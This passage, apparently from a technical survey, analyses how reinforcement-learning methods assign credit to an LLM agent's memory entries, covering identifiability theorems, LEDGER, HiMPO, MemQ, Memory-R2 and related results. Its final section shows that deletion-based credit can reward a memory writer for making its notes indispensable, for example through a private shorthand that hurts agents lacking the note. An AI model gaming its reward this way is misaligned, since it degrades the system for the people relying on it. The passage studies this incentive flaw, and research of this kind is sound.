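Only the last term shrinks as *n* grows. For the greeting, σ² is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the error is 0.819 after ten retrievals and 0.810 after a thousand. Subtracting the baseline from every score would remove the larger part of the error, but the bias of 0.3 would remain. The running update with a fixed α also never averages out the noise. With α = 0.3, its variance settles at 0.3/1.7, or about 18 percent, of the variance of a single reward, so the score stays as noisy as an average over about six tasks.

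### Fewer entries, same reward

One might hope to correct bad scores by retrieving neglected entries more often. Yang and colleagues tried this by adding a bonus for rarely retrieved entries to MemRL. In a test on operating-system tasks, they erased the useful content of 10 percent of the initial entries but kept the titles, so that searches still returned them. They then counted how often these blank entries gained credit:

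| Method | Success in round ten (%) | Positive updates to blank entries | Blank entries in the final store (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemRL | 79.2 | 3.7 | 1.02 |
| MemRL with exploration bonus | 78.4 | 7.2 | 1.20 |
| RoMeRL | 82.0 | 2.4 | 0.15 |

The bonus roughly doubled the undeserved credit. The loss in success was small, at 0.8 points.

RoMeRL uses the same update rule as MemRL but applies it to far fewer entries. For each task, it stores at most four attempts: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the most recent failure, and a failure that has earned a high score. It discards any new attempt that doesn't fill one of these places. Because there are fewer entries, each gets more feedback. On the operating-system tasks, 9.0 percent of entries had received no feedback, compared with 44.9 percent under MemRL. The memory was 84 percent smaller, and the average over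 ten measures of success on three benchmarks rose from 72.4 to 75.3 percent.

These gains are useful, but the replacement rule probably accounts for much of them, since better attempts replaced most of the blanks within three rounds in the blank-entry test. The gains don't come from better credit for a given entry, because each score still estimates the average reward, including the bias. A new attempt also inherits the score of the one it replaces, so its starting score doesn't reflect its own results. With α = 0.3, about 17 percent of any initial error remains after five updates. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not fully solve the problem of causal credit.

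### Two entries at a time

Even a log free of this bias may not be enough to determine an entry's value. Behnam treats the log as an experiment that nobody designed and asks which values can be inferred from it.

Suppose that every search returns exactly two of the assistant's three entries: a and b, which both give the test setting, and c. The assistant sometimes guesses a missing fact and sometimes makes a mistake, so its success rates are no longer 0 and 1. They are 30 percent with a and b, and 70 percent with either a and c or b and c. Suppose also that contributions simply add up, so that the success rate is a baseline plus the values of the two retrieved entries. The log then supplies three equations for four unknowns, and all of the following solutions fit it perfectly:

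| Baseline | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Rate with a, b | Rate with a, c | Rate with b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Entry a is harmful in the top row, useless in the middle row and helpful in the bottom row. To get from one solution to another, add some number *s* to the value of every entry and subtract 2*s* from the baseline. For any two entries *i* and *j* with values β<sub>*i*</sub> and β<sub>*j*</sub>, and a baseline β<sub>0</sub>, the prediction stays the same:

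$$(\beta_0 - 2s) + (\beta_i + s) + (\beta_j + s) = \beta_0 + \beta_i + \beta_j.$$

More tasks would make the estimates of the three success rates more precise, but they would not provide evidence for one row over another. The log contains no task that the assistant did with one entry, with all three or with none, so it can't show how much of the assistant's success is due to its memory.

### The top-*k* theorem

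Most retrieval systems return the *k* entries that best match the query, for a fixed *k*. Behnam proves that a log from such a system does not determine the value of any entry, however many tasks the log records.

The theorem assumes that a task's expected outcome depends only on the query and the set of retrieved entries. It also assumes that this outcome, averaged over queries, is a sum of contributions from sets of at most *d* entries. With *d* = 1, individual entries' contributions add up, as in the table, while a larger *d* allows for joint effects. The theorem holds for every *d*, since allowing joint effects only adds unknowns. An entry's value here is its Shapley value, which for *d* = 1 is the entry's own contribution.

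The core of the proof is short. Take any value function *v* that fits the log and change it to

$$v'(S) = v(S) + s\,(|S| - k),$$

where |*S*| is the number of entries in *S*. Every set in the log has *k* entries, so the added term is 0 for all of them, and *v*′ predicts the same outcomes as *v*. But under *v*′ each entry adds *s* more to any set it joins, which raises its Shapley value by *s*. If outcomes are pass or fail and every true success probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, a small enough *s* keeps all the probabilities valid. Two different values then produce exactly the same data, and no statistical method can converge on the right one.

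The log is still enough to determine differences in value between entries. In all three rows of the table, c is worth 0.4 more than a. That difference is enough to decide which of the two to retrieve, but not whether a belongs in the store or whether its writer deserves a reward for it.

Comparing entries also requires searches that return them in enough different combinations. If two entries always appear together, only the sum of their values can be determined. If no two questions share any entries, a question that the agent answers only once can determine the value of at most one of its entries, even if the retrieval size varies.

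Behnam checked the logs of 14 standard benchmarks, including LoCoMo and LongMemEval, in 55 configurations. None of the logs determined the value of a single entry. This is unsurprising given the theorem, because in every configuration all searches within a given context return the same number of entries. The audit mainly shows how common this convention is. Twelve of the benchmarks also give each question, document or conversation its own store.

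Some deployed systems may avoid the theorem's condition by accident. MemRL discards entries below a similarity threshold and uses no memory when nothing passes it, so the number of retrieved entries can vary. But searches return few entries for unfamiliar tasks, which are probably harder, so the log would make small retrievals look worse than they are. The same kind of bias produces the memory-reward trap.

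### Retrieving entries in order to value them

Deliberately varying the number of entries retrieved can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the assistant also did some tasks with only c in its context and succeeded at 60 percent of them. The baseline and the value of c must then add up to 0.6, so only the bottom row of the table fits.

Varying the size is not sufficient if the search always takes the top of one fixed ranking. The top three entries for a question are then also among its top five and top eight, so they always appear together, and their combined value can trade off against the baseline. Behnam's method, LEDGER, therefore changes retrieval in several ways:

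- All questions share one store.
- The number of entries to retrieve varies at random between three, five and eight.
- About 40 percent of the places go to the least-used of the 20 entries most similar to the query, and the rest go to the most similar entries.

With five places, for example, the search returns the three best matches and two other relevant entries that have rarely been retrieved. As the retrieval counts change, the same question returns different combinations of entries. LEDGER then estimates each value that can be determined from the log, with a confidence interval, and marks the rest as undetermined. Ordinary regression software would return a number for every entry without showing which ones the data support.

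Behnam tested this on HotpotQA, a benchmark that provides about ten paragraphs with each question. The test pooled the paragraphs for 300 questions into one store of 2,971 entries. With varied sizes but ordinary ranking, 0.1% of entries had a determined value. LEDGER raised this to 79.7%.

LEDGER can also merge entries that have identical retrieval histories and value each group as a unit. On a smaller log of 992 entries, merging left 869 units and raised the determined fraction from 0.815 to 0.992. Because merging doesn't depend on what the entries contain, two unrelated notes that searches always return together would become one unit, and the paraphrases a and b would stay separate if searches returned them on different tasks.

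The neglected entries sometimes displace better ones. On 1,600 held-out HotpotQA questions, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.9 to 4.2. On LoCoMo it rose by 2.7 points, and on LongMemEval the change was too small to distinguish from zero. The difference seems to depend on how well the ordinary search works. It already finds 93 percent of the relevant evidence on HotpotQA, which leaves much to displace, but only 24 percent on LoCoMo. Within HotpotQA, the whole loss came from questions for which the ordinary search had found all the evidence. Purely random changes to retrieval lowered accuracy more, by at least 13.3 points to determine 98 percent of the values.

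### How much a determined value is worth

The figure of 0.797 comes from favourable conditions. The system retrieved entries for each of the 300 questions 24 times, and few users ask the same thing that often. LEDGER improved accuracy on LoCoMo, but it determined only 0.321 of the values on two conversations from that corpus, with half as many passes. In a preregistered test on three of the audited benchmarks, the changes to retrieval determined 46, 13 and 8 percent of values, all below the test's thresholds.

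Pooling can also lower accuracy. On LongMemEval, answering from one shared store instead of each question's own store lowered it by 15.7 points. The comparisons above leave out this loss, which matters less for an agent that has a single store anyway.

The fractions for real benchmarks also assume that the entries' contributions add up, which is false for pairs such as a and c. Including a joint effect for each pair of entries would give the HotpotQA store about 4.4 million unknowns, far more than the 7,200 retrievals in the log could determine.

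A determined value also isn't necessarily a causal effect. LEDGER still chooses entries by their relevance to the query, so task difficulty can still affect the estimates. Behnam acknowledges that values from such logs describe an association between retrieving an entry and succeeding. LEDGER can therefore give a precise, well-determined value to an entry that is in the memory-reward trap.

It is also uncertain whether these estimates improve decisions. In a simulation with known Shapley values, LEDGER's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true values for the 31 of 40 entries it reported. When it scored all 40 by splitting the value of each merged group equally, the correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.72 for average reward. But when the simulated agent could keep only 30 percent of its entries, ranking them by average reward led to 7.1 successes in 300 tasks, against 5.5 for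 LEDGER. Even the true Shapley values led to only 6.5, perhaps because an entry's average value across many sets poorly predicts its value in a small store. The differences are small, and Behnam did not complete the planned test on real data.

### Repeating the task

The theorem applies to someone who has only the log. It does not limit a developer who can repeat a task with chosen sets of entries, as leave-one-out and Shapley sampling require, because those sets can differ in size. Leave-one-out works even when the searches with and without the entry both return *k* entries, because it then compares the entry with its replacement.

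Repeating the task also controls for task difficulty, because both runs use the same request. Training systems can usually do this, since they already run each task several times, but an agent in ordinary use often can't, because it can't undo a deployment or recreate a customer's problem.

Such an agent could instead withhold one retrieved entry at random on a small share of its tasks. The retrieval size would then vary for a reason unrelated to difficulty, and comparing tasks with and without the entry would give an unbiased estimate of its effect on the tasks for which searches return it. However, some users would get an answer from an agent that lacked a note it needed, and a rarely retrieved entry might take years to accumulate enough comparisons.

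## From the value of an entry to a reward for writing it

Knowing the exact value of every entry would still not determine how to reward the writer. Deleting entries, averaging over sets of them and withholding them at random all measure how a finished entry affects a reader. Training, however, changes how likely the writer is to take an action, such as storing a fact, merging two notes or leaving a remark unrecorded. Some of these actions leave no entry to evaluate, and some matter mainly because of what the agent does next.

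### A note that led to a better one

Suppose the coding assistant works on the repository in three sessions. In the first, it stores entry a (the tests need the database mode "local") and entry e ("deployment is undocumented, but Priya knows how it works"). In the second, it retrieves e, asks Priya and stores entry c (the location of the deploy script). In the third, it has to test and deploy a fix overnight, with nobody to ask. It retrieves a and c and succeeds.

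Deleting entry e just before the third session changes nothing, because c already contains what Priya knew. But if the assistant had never written e, it would not have asked her, and the store would lack c too. In contrast, deleting entry a before the third session makes the task fail, but if entry a had never been written, the assistant would have recorded the setting in the second session, when the tests failed again.

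| Entry | Effect of deleting it before the last task | Effect of never writing it |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 |
| e | 0 | 1 |

The middle column is the presence counterfactual, which leave-one-out credit measures, and the last column is the action counterfactual. Let *M* again be the final store, and let *M*<sup>(−*i*)</sup> be the final store that results when the writer stores nothing in place of write *i* and everything afterwards runs again. The action effect is then

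$$D_i^{\text{action}} = G(M) - G(M^{(-i)}).$$

The writer chooses whether to write an entry, so its reward should ideally be based on the action effect. The presence effect is much easier to measure because it only requires repeating the final task once. Measuring the action effect requires rerunning every session after the write, several times if those sessions involve chance.

### Checking entry credit against replay

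Jia and colleagues, who compute entry credits from deletion tests, measured how far these credits differ from the effect of the operation that produced the entry. They sampled 300 operations (180 writes and 120 merges), replaced each one with storing nothing, replayed the rest of the episode with the same random seed, and recorded the change in the final exam score. The entry credits had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes (95 percent interval 0.66 to 0.77). The correlation was 0.78 for writes alone and 0.61 for merges.

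The credit was too high in 12 percent of cases, because later merges would have made up for the missing write, as with entry a. It was too low in 7 percent, because the write had created an entry that later merges added information to. Entry e is a more extreme example of this underestimate.

Using the replay results instead would have reversed the update for 8.7 percent of the operations. Merges accounted for 83 percent of these reversals. Almost one in five merges was affected, compared with about one in forty writes. The reversed updates were mostly small, and together they changed the gradient by less than 5 percent of its size.

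In this setting, entry credit is a fair substitute for replay, at least for plain writes. LoCoMo's conversations are recordings, so nothing the writer stores can change what the speakers say next. An early entry can affect later ones only through the writer's own merging and skipping. Entry credit may be a worse substitute for agents that act. Entry e mattered because it changed what the assistant did in the second session, and the replay sample contains no effects of that kind.

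### Actions that leave no entry to delete

The direct way to test a skip, or a decision not to write an entry, is to add the missing entry and repeat the task, but someone would first have to write that entry. Jia and colleagues instead rely on their penalty for missed facts and on the critic, which scores actions in advance. When a skip is correct, such as when the agent ignores a greeting, the critic gives the only immediate positive signal.

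The critic needed examples of bad skips, which are rare in the logs. Jia and colleagues made 2,100 of them by taking writes that had proved necessary, replacing each with a skip in the same context and labelling the result a miss. They added these, along with 1,900 pointless writes and 1,400 merges into the wrong entry, to the 20,600 logged operations. In a test on a separate conversation, the critic ranked misses and correct skips in the right order about 95 percent of the time. They constructed the test misses in the same way, so the figure may overstate how well the critic spots natural ones. Even so, removing the critic lowered final accuracy by 6.5 points.

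Deleting a merged entry removes everything the writer added to it, so it is hard to isolate the credit for a single merge. Jia and colleagues instead deleted individual versions from 200 merged entries. The versions that the reader had cited accounted for 84 percent of the answers that became wrong. Most of the credit for a merged entry therefore belongs to a few of its contributions.

**Deletions.** Jia and colleagues don't allow deletions, partly because a writer could destroy evidence permanently and partly because questions about the past often need old values. A system that does allow them could reverse the leave-one-out test by restoring the deleted entry *x* and repeating the task:

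$$D_x^{\text{deletion}} = G(M) - G(M\cup\{x\}).$$

This is positive if *x* would have misled the reader and negative if the reader needed it. The system would have to keep deleted entries where the agent can't access them. The test also has the same weakness as leave-one-out when entries are duplicated.

**Overwrites.** An overwrite replaces one text with another, so the natural comparison is between the old text and the new one. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HiMPO*, make this comparison for agents that keep a single summary and rewrite it at every step of a long search task. Let *m<sub>t</sub>* be the new summary, *m*<sub>*t*−1</sub> the old one, and *z*\* the correct answer. They compute

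$$\Delta_t = S(H_t, m_t, z^*) - S(H_t, m_{t-1}, z^*),$$

where *S* is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the correct answer, and *H<sub>t</sub>* is the rest of the context, including the latest search result. If the old summary contained the location of the deploy script and the new one drops it, the probability of the right answer might fall from 0.60 to 0.02. For a one-token answer, Δ is then ln(0.02/0.60), or about −3.4. Because Δ measures support for the correct answer, preserving a stale note earns no credit for being influential.

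### Bad memory or bad search results

The same comparison helps separate memory errors from tool errors. Suppose a search tool returns a false statement, the agent records it faithfully in its summary, and the final answer is wrong. An outcome reward penalises the summary along with everything else. In HiMPO, both sides of the comparison have the false search result in context, so repeating it in the summary changes little and Δ stays near zero.

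The method turns Δ into a reward in two further stages. First, a filter gives Δ more weight when it agrees with a separate signal, which is whether showing the model the correct answer makes this summary more probable, relative to the summaries in other attempts. Second, the method passes part of the credit at each step back to earlier steps, since a summary may become useful only after the next search. Only the summary's tokens receive this credit, in addition to the outcome reward that every token receives.

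The experimenters then planted false search results. HiMPO gave faithful summaries only 42 percent as much credit or blame as MemPO, an earlier method that rewards summaries by how well they support the answer. The figure was 58 percent after adjusting for HiMPO's behaviour on clean data. When the experimenters removed a summary step, HiMPO located the damage in 68 percent of cases and MemPO in 41 percent. Average F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 37.6 to 40.2 on a search benchmark with two to ten questions per task.

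The fixed context has a drawback that is not visible in these averages. If a true fact has just arrived and the new summary omits it, the fact is still in the context on both sides of the comparison, so Δ should again be close to zero. By the next step, both summaries lack the fact. The comparison therefore seems better at detecting the loss of an old fact than the failure to record a new one.

A direct check of single credits was also less encouraging than the averages. On 250 attempts, Yan, Shen and colleagues replaced a new summary with the old one and measured the effect on the final answer. Undoing the rewrite with the highest credit lowered F1 by 0.030, compared with 0.011 for a random rewrite and 0.003 for the lowest-ranked. But across all rewrites, the rank correlation between credit and effect was only 0.16. That is better than the −0.08 for MemPO's credits, but credit is still a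 weak predictor of any one rewrite's effect.

### Following credit back to earlier entries

Entry e gets no credit from deletion because its whole contribution went through c. A system that records which entries the agent had retrieved when it wrote c can pass some of c's credit back. Liao and colleagues do this in MemQ. Whenever a task produces a new entry, the system stores the entries retrieved for that task as its parents. After a later task with reward *R*, each retrieved entry *m* has an error

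$$\delta(m) = R + \gamma\,Q(m_{\text{new}}) - Q(m),$$

where *Q* is an entry's current score and *m*<sub>new</sub> is the entry that the task just produced. The retrieved entry moves by αδ, with α the learning rate, and an ancestor *d* links further back moves by α(γλ)<sup>*d*</sup>δ. Both γ and λ lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose every score starts at 0.5, and the assistant retrieves only c for a deployment and succeeds. With γ = λ = 0.5, the error is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. With α = 0.3, c gains 0.225. Entry e, one link back, gains a quarter of that, or about 0.056, although the assistant didn't retrieve it for this task. The reduction depends on the number of links, not elapsed time, so an entry written a year ago can still receive credit.

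Removing the links by setting λ = 0, which stops credit from reaching ancestors, lowered success on held-out tasks by 8.6 points on a coding benchmark, 4.4 on function calling and 4.9 on data science. Passing back too much credit also lowered success. On the coding benchmark, success during learning was about 66 percent with λ = 0.3 and 60 percent with λ = 0.9.

However, a parent link shows only that an entry was in the context, not that it helped. If the note that the user said good morning was in the context when the assistant wrote c, it also becomes a parent and gains as much as e. MemQ can therefore spread undeserved credit across generations of entries. Its language model also stays frozen, so the scores improve retrieval but do not train the model to write entries.

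Yue, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mem-T*, do train the writer. For each question, their system tries many search sequences, which branch from one another like a tree, and gives each final answer an advantage *A* relative to the others. An operation that processed some turn of the conversation then gets the score

$$S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} A_\ell\,\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{turn contains the evidence}] + 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{entry retrieved in attempt } \ell]\big),$$

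where *L* is the number of final answers. The system ranks operations of each type separately, keeps the better half and trains the writer to imitate them. Ranking by type keeps deletions from having to compete with new entries.

The formula's first indicator is the same for every attempt at a question, and the advantages compare those attempts with one another, so the advantages should largely cancel in the average. Much of the ranking may then depend on the smaller term, which is positive when an entry appears more often in the better attempts. Unlike average reward, this term controls for a question's difficulty, because it compares attempts at the same question. It still can't separate the effects of entries that always appear together.

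Training the writer this way raised F1 on LoCoMo from 55.4 to 58.7. Yue and colleagues did not compare their scores with a random choice of operations, so some of this gain may come from imitating valid operations from the same task.

### Trying several continuations

One can estimate an action's effect more directly by trying several continuations and averaging the results. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System*, train a builder that extracts facts, a summarizer that condenses them and a responder that answers. The builder makes several attempts, each attempt leads to several summaries, and each summary leads to several answers. An action's credit is the average reward of the answers that follow from it, and the builder's credit is also adjusted to discourage long output.

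Suppose one set of facts leads to two summaries. If the first summary produces two correct answers and the second produces one correct and one wrong, the summaries get 1 and 0.5, and the builder gets their average, 0.75, before the length adjustment. No one has to label the important facts, and an omission lowers the builder's score without any special rule. But the score covers the builder's whole output, so it does not distinguish one entry from another.

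With Qwen models, accuracy on PersonaMem, a benchmark of questions about long user histories, was 60 to 64 percent when all three roles received the plain outcome reward and 69 to 75 percent with branching. On the longest histories, most of the gain disappeared if either the builder or the summarizer received the plain reward instead. But Mao and colleagues train on the one session each question concerns, so the branches never include a later session in which the writer changes the store again.

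Another weakness is that the training update compares summaries from different builder attempts, taking one from each. A good summary can therefore score below a worse one that is based on better facts.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration*, avoid this by comparing only alternatives that start from an identical context. Their method, C3, concerns messages between cooperating agents. It freezes the conversation just before a message, samples several alternative messages, and lets the agents continue from each. The credit for alternative *j* is its average result minus the average result of the others:

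$$A_j = \bar R_j - b_{-j}.$$

The method would also work for a memory writer. Starting from one frozen store, the writer might record the exact path of the deploy script, record only that a script exists, or record nothing. If the average results of these three options are 1, 0.5 and 0, their credits are 0.75, 0 and −0.75. Recording nothing gets a score like any other action, and so would a merge or a deletion.

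Subtracting *b*<sub>−*j*</sub> reduces noise without biasing the update. The alternatives are independent samples, so the average of the others does not depend on action *a<sub>j</sub>*. For any such baseline *b*, context *h* and policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid h)\big] = b\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid h) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1.

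Chen and colleagues report better final performance than established methods on five mathematics and coding benchmarks. For memory, the obstacle is the amount of computation required. An episode like Jia and colleagues' has 37 decisions. Testing three alternatives at each one, with half the episode left to replay on average, takes about as much computation as running 55 full episodes. Repeating the tests to reduce noise would take even more.

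### Fair comparisons between different stores

*Memory-R2*, by Yan and colleagues (a different team from HiMPO's), reduces this computation by replaying one session at a time. It starts from a problem with GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task. Suppose four attempts go through the same two sessions. In the first session, two attempts store the test setting and two do not. In the second, all four store the location of the deploy script in the same words. A later task needs both facts, so the two attempts that stored the test setting score 1 and the other two score 0. GRPO then gives the identical second-session writes an advantage of +1 in the successful attempts and −1 in the failed ones.

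Yan and colleagues describe such comparisons as noisy or biased, and noise seems the larger problem. By the argument above, a baseline that does not depend on the write leaves the average update correct, so apart from GRPO's rescaling, the opposite pushes should cancel over many groups. But with dozens of sessions and only a few attempts, that may take a very long time.

Their writer is one model with 7 billion parameters that plays two roles. As the extractor, it picks out facts, and as the manager, it inserts, updates or deletes entries. A separate, frozen model uses the store to answer questions. The reward for session *t* is the F1 score on only the questions whose evidence lies in that session (the set *Q<sub>t</sub>*), minus a penalty if the store grows too large.

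The global branch runs 16 attempts through the entire conversation, up to 32 sessions, and scores the final store *M<sub>T</sub>*. The local branch selects about half of the sessions. For each one, it takes the store that one of the 16 attempts had just before the session, runs that session four more times from there, and scores each result immediately:

$$r_t^{\text{global}} = R(M_T, Q_t), \qquad r_t^{\text{local}} = R(M_t, Q_t).$$

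The four local attempts start from the same store, so any difference between them comes from the session itself or from random variation in the answers. The local score shows whether the writer recorded the session's facts in a form the reader can use. Only the global score depends on whether those facts survive later sessions.

Training began with conversations cut to 8 sessions, then moved to 16 and finally 32. It used only two LoCoMo conversations, with 328 questions, and the test used seven others. With a 7-billion-parameter model in every role, the system reached an F1 of 50.6, compared with 43.1 for Memory-R1, an earlier system trained on outcomes. The ablations used a larger answering model:

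| Variant | F1 | Judged correct (%) | Evidence missing from store (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.7 | 87.1 | 6.7 |
| Standard GRPO | 46.6 | 82.8 | 10.2 |
| 32 sessions from the start | 24.1 | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| Longer outputs weigh more in training | 43.5 | 77.2 | 8.3 |
| One role extracts and edits | 39.1 | 72.6 | 18.0 |
| Separate models for the two roles | 44.3 | 78.9 | 33.0 |
| Only the manager trained | 45.3 | 81.2 | 16.1 |
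| Only the extractor trained | 28.3 | 52.9 | 56.5 |

The fairer comparison adds about 3 points of F1, well above the spread of 0.6 between runs of the full method. More training data is unlikely to explain the gain, since the local branch adds only about an eighth to the number of sessions run. Gradually lengthening the histories adds far more, 25.5 points, and training still had to begin with short histories even with fairer credit. When it started with 32 sessions, validation F1 rose to 0.47 and then collapsed to 0.27 as early mistakes spread through the store.

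Scoring each session only on its own questions also misplaces some of the blame. Suppose the writer stores the location of the deploy script in session 2 and wrongly deletes it in session 5. The question about the script belongs to session 2, so the global branch lowers the reward for session 2, where the writer did nothing wrong. Neither branch lowers the reward for session 5 because of the lost fact, and if the store was over its size limit, the deletion even reduces that session's penalty. Preventing such deletions is therefore left to the manager's prompt, which forbids dropping facts unless new information contradicts them.

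Entry e, which records whom to ask, has the same problem in reverse. The script's location first appears in the later session where Priya reveals it, so the session that wrote e gets no reward from the question in either branch. Scoring each local attempt on all questions whose evidence had appeared so far would expose the wrongful deletion with little extra computation, but crediting e would require running the later sessions again.

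## Whether entry-level credit still rewards planning across sessions

If a deployment in May succeeds because of a note written in March, deleting the note in May shows this, and the decision to write it gets the credit. Entry-level credit therefore seems to give a writer as much reason to plan across sessions as the outcome reward does, though this depends on what the deletion leaves in place.

### The argument from subtraction

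Suppose that a writer has seen the history *h* of a session and now chooses the text *e* of one entry. Let *G*(*e*) be the success rate on later tasks with that entry, and *G*(∅) the success rate if it writes nothing. The argument that entry-level credit still rewards planning has three steps:

1. The credit *G*(*e*) − *G*(∅) depends on how later tasks turn out.
2. The outcome without the entry, *G*(∅), does not depend on what the entry says.
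3. Subtracting *G*(∅) therefore lowers the score of every possible entry by the same amount. This leaves their ranking and the expected policy gradient unchanged, and only reduces noise.

Suppose later tasks succeed 50 percent of the time with no entry, 55 percent with a vague note about the deploy script and 80 percent with its exact path. The outcome reward is 0.55 for the vague note and 0.80 for the exact one, while the entry credits are 0.05 and 0.30. The exact note scores 0.25 higher under both measures.

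Difference rewards rely on the same fact. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024) points out that an agent's best choice stays the same when its marginal contribution replaces its original payoff.

The expected gradient also stays the same, because *G*(∅) is a baseline that does not depend on the entry, so its contribution averages to zero. The average of alternative actions plays the same role in C3, the method of Chen and colleagues. The equality they prove is exact only for the version of the model that generated the alternatives. Once the model changes, the old reruns are slightly out of date.

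In the system of Jia and colleagues, a write earns rewards only up to the exam at the end of its own session. One of the eight competing stores, picked at random, then carries over to the next session, but nothing that happens there changes the update for the earlier write. The exam stands in for later sessions, and the writer learns to prepare for questions that might come up in the future.

### How much noise disappears

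Suppose that 45 percent of later tasks succeed whatever the store contains, 45 percent fail regardless, and 10 percent succeed only with a certain entry. Under the outcome reward, the success rate is 0.55 with this entry and 0.45 with a useless one, so a training algorithm must detect a difference of 0.1 to tell them apart. Each single result has a variance of about 0.25, so the difference between two results has a variance of about 0.50. If the algorithm also runs each task without the entry and subtracts that result, the useless entry always scores 0, and the useful one scores 1 on a tenth of the tasks and 0 on the rest. The variance of the comparison falls to 0.09, so the algorithm needs 5.5 times fewer tasks, but because each task takes two runs, it needs only about 2.75 times fewer runs.

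The subtraction works because both runs face the same task. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, a method that gives each action in an episode its own Shapley value, derive the general formula. If both outcomes have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, then

$$\text{Var}\big(G(e)-G(\varnothing)\big) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

The outcome alone has variance σ², so subtracting reduces variance only if ρ is above one half. In the illustration, ρ is 0.82. If a reader's answers vary a lot from run to run, ρ could fall below one half, and subtracting would then add noise.

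Li and colleagues' method can do much better than standard policy gradient methods, but it needs a simulator that can rerun the episode with different actions. In one of their tests, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, and there was random noise at every step. Their method learned the right first action in all runs, compared with about 58 percent of runs for REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, and about 5 percent for PPO, a popular successor.

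Jia and colleagues' learning curves are harder to interpret. Training with the outcome reward alone took 9,600 attempts to reach 64.0 percent on a development conversation, while the full method took about 120. That is roughly a fiftyfold reduction after counting the extra model calls for deletion tests, though the one-off work of preparing the system cancels it at this threshold. But the outcome-only writer was still at 64.0 percent after 28,000 attempts, while the full method finished at 78.0 percent after 1,712. If the two rewards differed only in noise, both writers should reach about the same score with enough training. Perhaps 28,000 attempts was not enough, but the rewards also differ in what they favour.

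The subtraction argument doesn't cover the reward used by Jia and colleagues, who say that their tiers do not estimate the ideal difference. Their exams have at most 24 questions, or 60 after a conversation's final session. On a 24-question exam, an entry that ten correct answers depend on adds 0.42 to the exam score, and an entry that one answer depends on adds 0.04, yet both get the top credit of 1.0. With the weights in their reward (5 for the exam score and 3 for the credit), the first entry adds about 5.1 to the reward and the second about 3.2. Two narrowly useful entries therefore add more reward than one broadly useful entry, although together they add only a fifth as much to the exam score.

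### Credit the writer loses

An outcome reward credits the writer for everything that goes right, including the user's clear instructions, the reader's skill and entries that other agents wrote. Entry-level credit removes these factors from the writer's reward. If the write could not have affected them, removing them takes out only noise and leaves the writer's incentives unchanged.

Entry-level credit does lose something when an entry's benefits continue without it. Suppose the coding assistant stores a note that deployment is undocumented, and a later session reads the note and adds a README file to the repository. Every deployment after that goes better, with or without the note. Deleting the note before one of these deployments changes nothing, so its credit is 0, even though a good planner would want to write this kind of note. The outcome reward would have included the improvement,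 however noisily.

In this case, the outcome without the entry differs from the outcome if the writer had never written it, because the README is still there. The second step of the argument therefore fails, and it can also fail in a more worrying direction.

### Entries that change later tasks

Let *x*(*e*) be the tasks that later sessions face after the writer has stored entry *e*, including the state of the repository they work on. Let *x*(∅) be the tasks they would have faced without it. The success rate then depends on both the entry and the tasks, and there are at least three ways to measure the entry's contribution:

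| Comparison | Credit for entry *e* |
|---|---|
| Full rerun | *G*(*e*, *x*(*e*)) − *G*(∅, *x*(∅)) |
| Deletion at reading time | *G*(*e*, *x*(*e*)) − *G*(∅, *x*(*e*)) |
| Tasks fixed in advance | *G*(*e*, *x*(∅)) − *G*(∅, *x*(∅)) |

The full rerun measures the action counterfactual, and deleting the entry at reading time measures the presence counterfactual. If the entry does not change later tasks, all three give the same number.

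These invented numbers show how much an entry's measured benefit can depend on the tasks used to test it. Entry A records the exact path of the deploy script. It doesn't change the later tasks themselves, but it raises their success rate from 0.5 to 0.8. Entry B introduces a private shorthand for naming build scripts. Later sessions adopt it, and the repository fills up with scripts that make sense only to someone who has read the note. On tasks involving these scripts, the success rate is 0.7 with the note and 0.1 without it. On the original tasks, which don't use the shorthand, it is 0.5 with or without the note.

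The table adds two cases. A worse shorthand leaves success at 0.4 with the note and 0 without it. The note that led to the README leaves success at 0.8 with or without the note. Neither the worse shorthand nor the note that led to the README helps on the original tasks.

| Entry | Full rerun | Deletion at reading time | Tasks fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: path of the deploy script | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
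| B: private shorthand | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Worse shorthand | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note that led to the README | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

With deletion at reading time, B earns twice as much as A, although A does more good. Even the worse shorthand earns more than A, and it leaves the agent less successful than if the writer had stored nothing. The credit for deletion differs from the credit for a full rerun by

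$$G(\varnothing, x(\varnothing)) - G(\varnothing, x(e)),$$

which is the harm that the entry has done to an agent that lacks it. This is 0.4 for B, 0.5 for the worse shorthand and −0.3 for the README note. Deletion at reading time therefore rewards a writer for making its entries needed, as well as for making them useful.

In terms of the gradient, the subtracted outcome now depends on *e*, so it no longer drops out. The expected update follows

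$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[G(e,x(e))\big] - \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[G(\varnothing,x(e))\big].$$

Training pushes success with the entry up and success without it down.

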